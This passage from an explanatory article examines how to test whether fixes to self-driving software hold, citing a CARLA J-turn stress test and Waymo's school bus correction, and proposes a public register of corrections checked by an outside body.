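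The researchers ran it 1,152 times in the CARLA simulator, once for every combination of six settings. These included the weather, with rain reducing the tyres' grip, and how long the car had stood still beforehand. The researchers also tightened the criteria for success. The original score used only the car's final heading, so a car could pass while still spinning or sliding. The new test measured the turn only while the controller was active and required the car to have settled by the end.

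The program passed 195 trials, or 16.9 percent. Only 20 trials failed because the car did not settle. In the other 937 failures, the car did not turn by the right amount, and in 299 of those it turned less than 30 degrees. The worst setting ranked best under a looser score based on the final heading.

The study shows how far a success rate can depend on conditions that training never varied, but the 16.9 percent figure is not a forecast for wet roads. Two of the six settings were the program's own thresholds for when to begin each phase of the turn, which the researchers deliberately moved away from the intended values. Every combination of settings also counted equally, however rare it would be. A J-turn on an empty road has little in common with ordinary driving.

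The same approach would suit a correction for school buses. Testers could vary what the retraining kept fixed, such as the make of bus, the angle of the sun, the number of lanes and the length of the stop. They could also use a criterion that was not part of the reward. Scoring whether the cars remained stopped until the signals ended would have revealed Waymo's fault, while scoring only whether they stopped would not, because they did stop.

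### What would settle the question

NHTSA's query could show whether Waymo's school bus correction held. If updated cars were still moving off because they classified themselves as blocking the bus, the correction failed and Waymo missed the failure in validation. A regulator should then demand better tests. If the later incidents had other causes, the correction may have held, but Waymo diagnosed the problem too narrowly and was too confident in announcing that it was fixed. In that case, a regulator should require the company to identify the cause of every known incident before marking the fault as resolved.

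One case cannot show how often corrections hold, especially a case that became famous because violations continued. Nobody outside the companies hears about a fault that engineers found in the logs, fixed once and never saw again. Developers could publish a register of their corrections, listing the version that introduced each one, the number of relevant encounters since, any failures and their causes, and any regressions that followed. An outside body would have to check the register against sources the developer doesn't control, such as cameras on school buses.

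If 48 of 50 corrections in such a register held for a year, in both new and old cities, people who expect repeated correction to converge would have the road evidence they now lack. If 20 of the 50 needed a second attempt, regulators would have good reason to keep cars out of the affected situations until each correction had its own track record.
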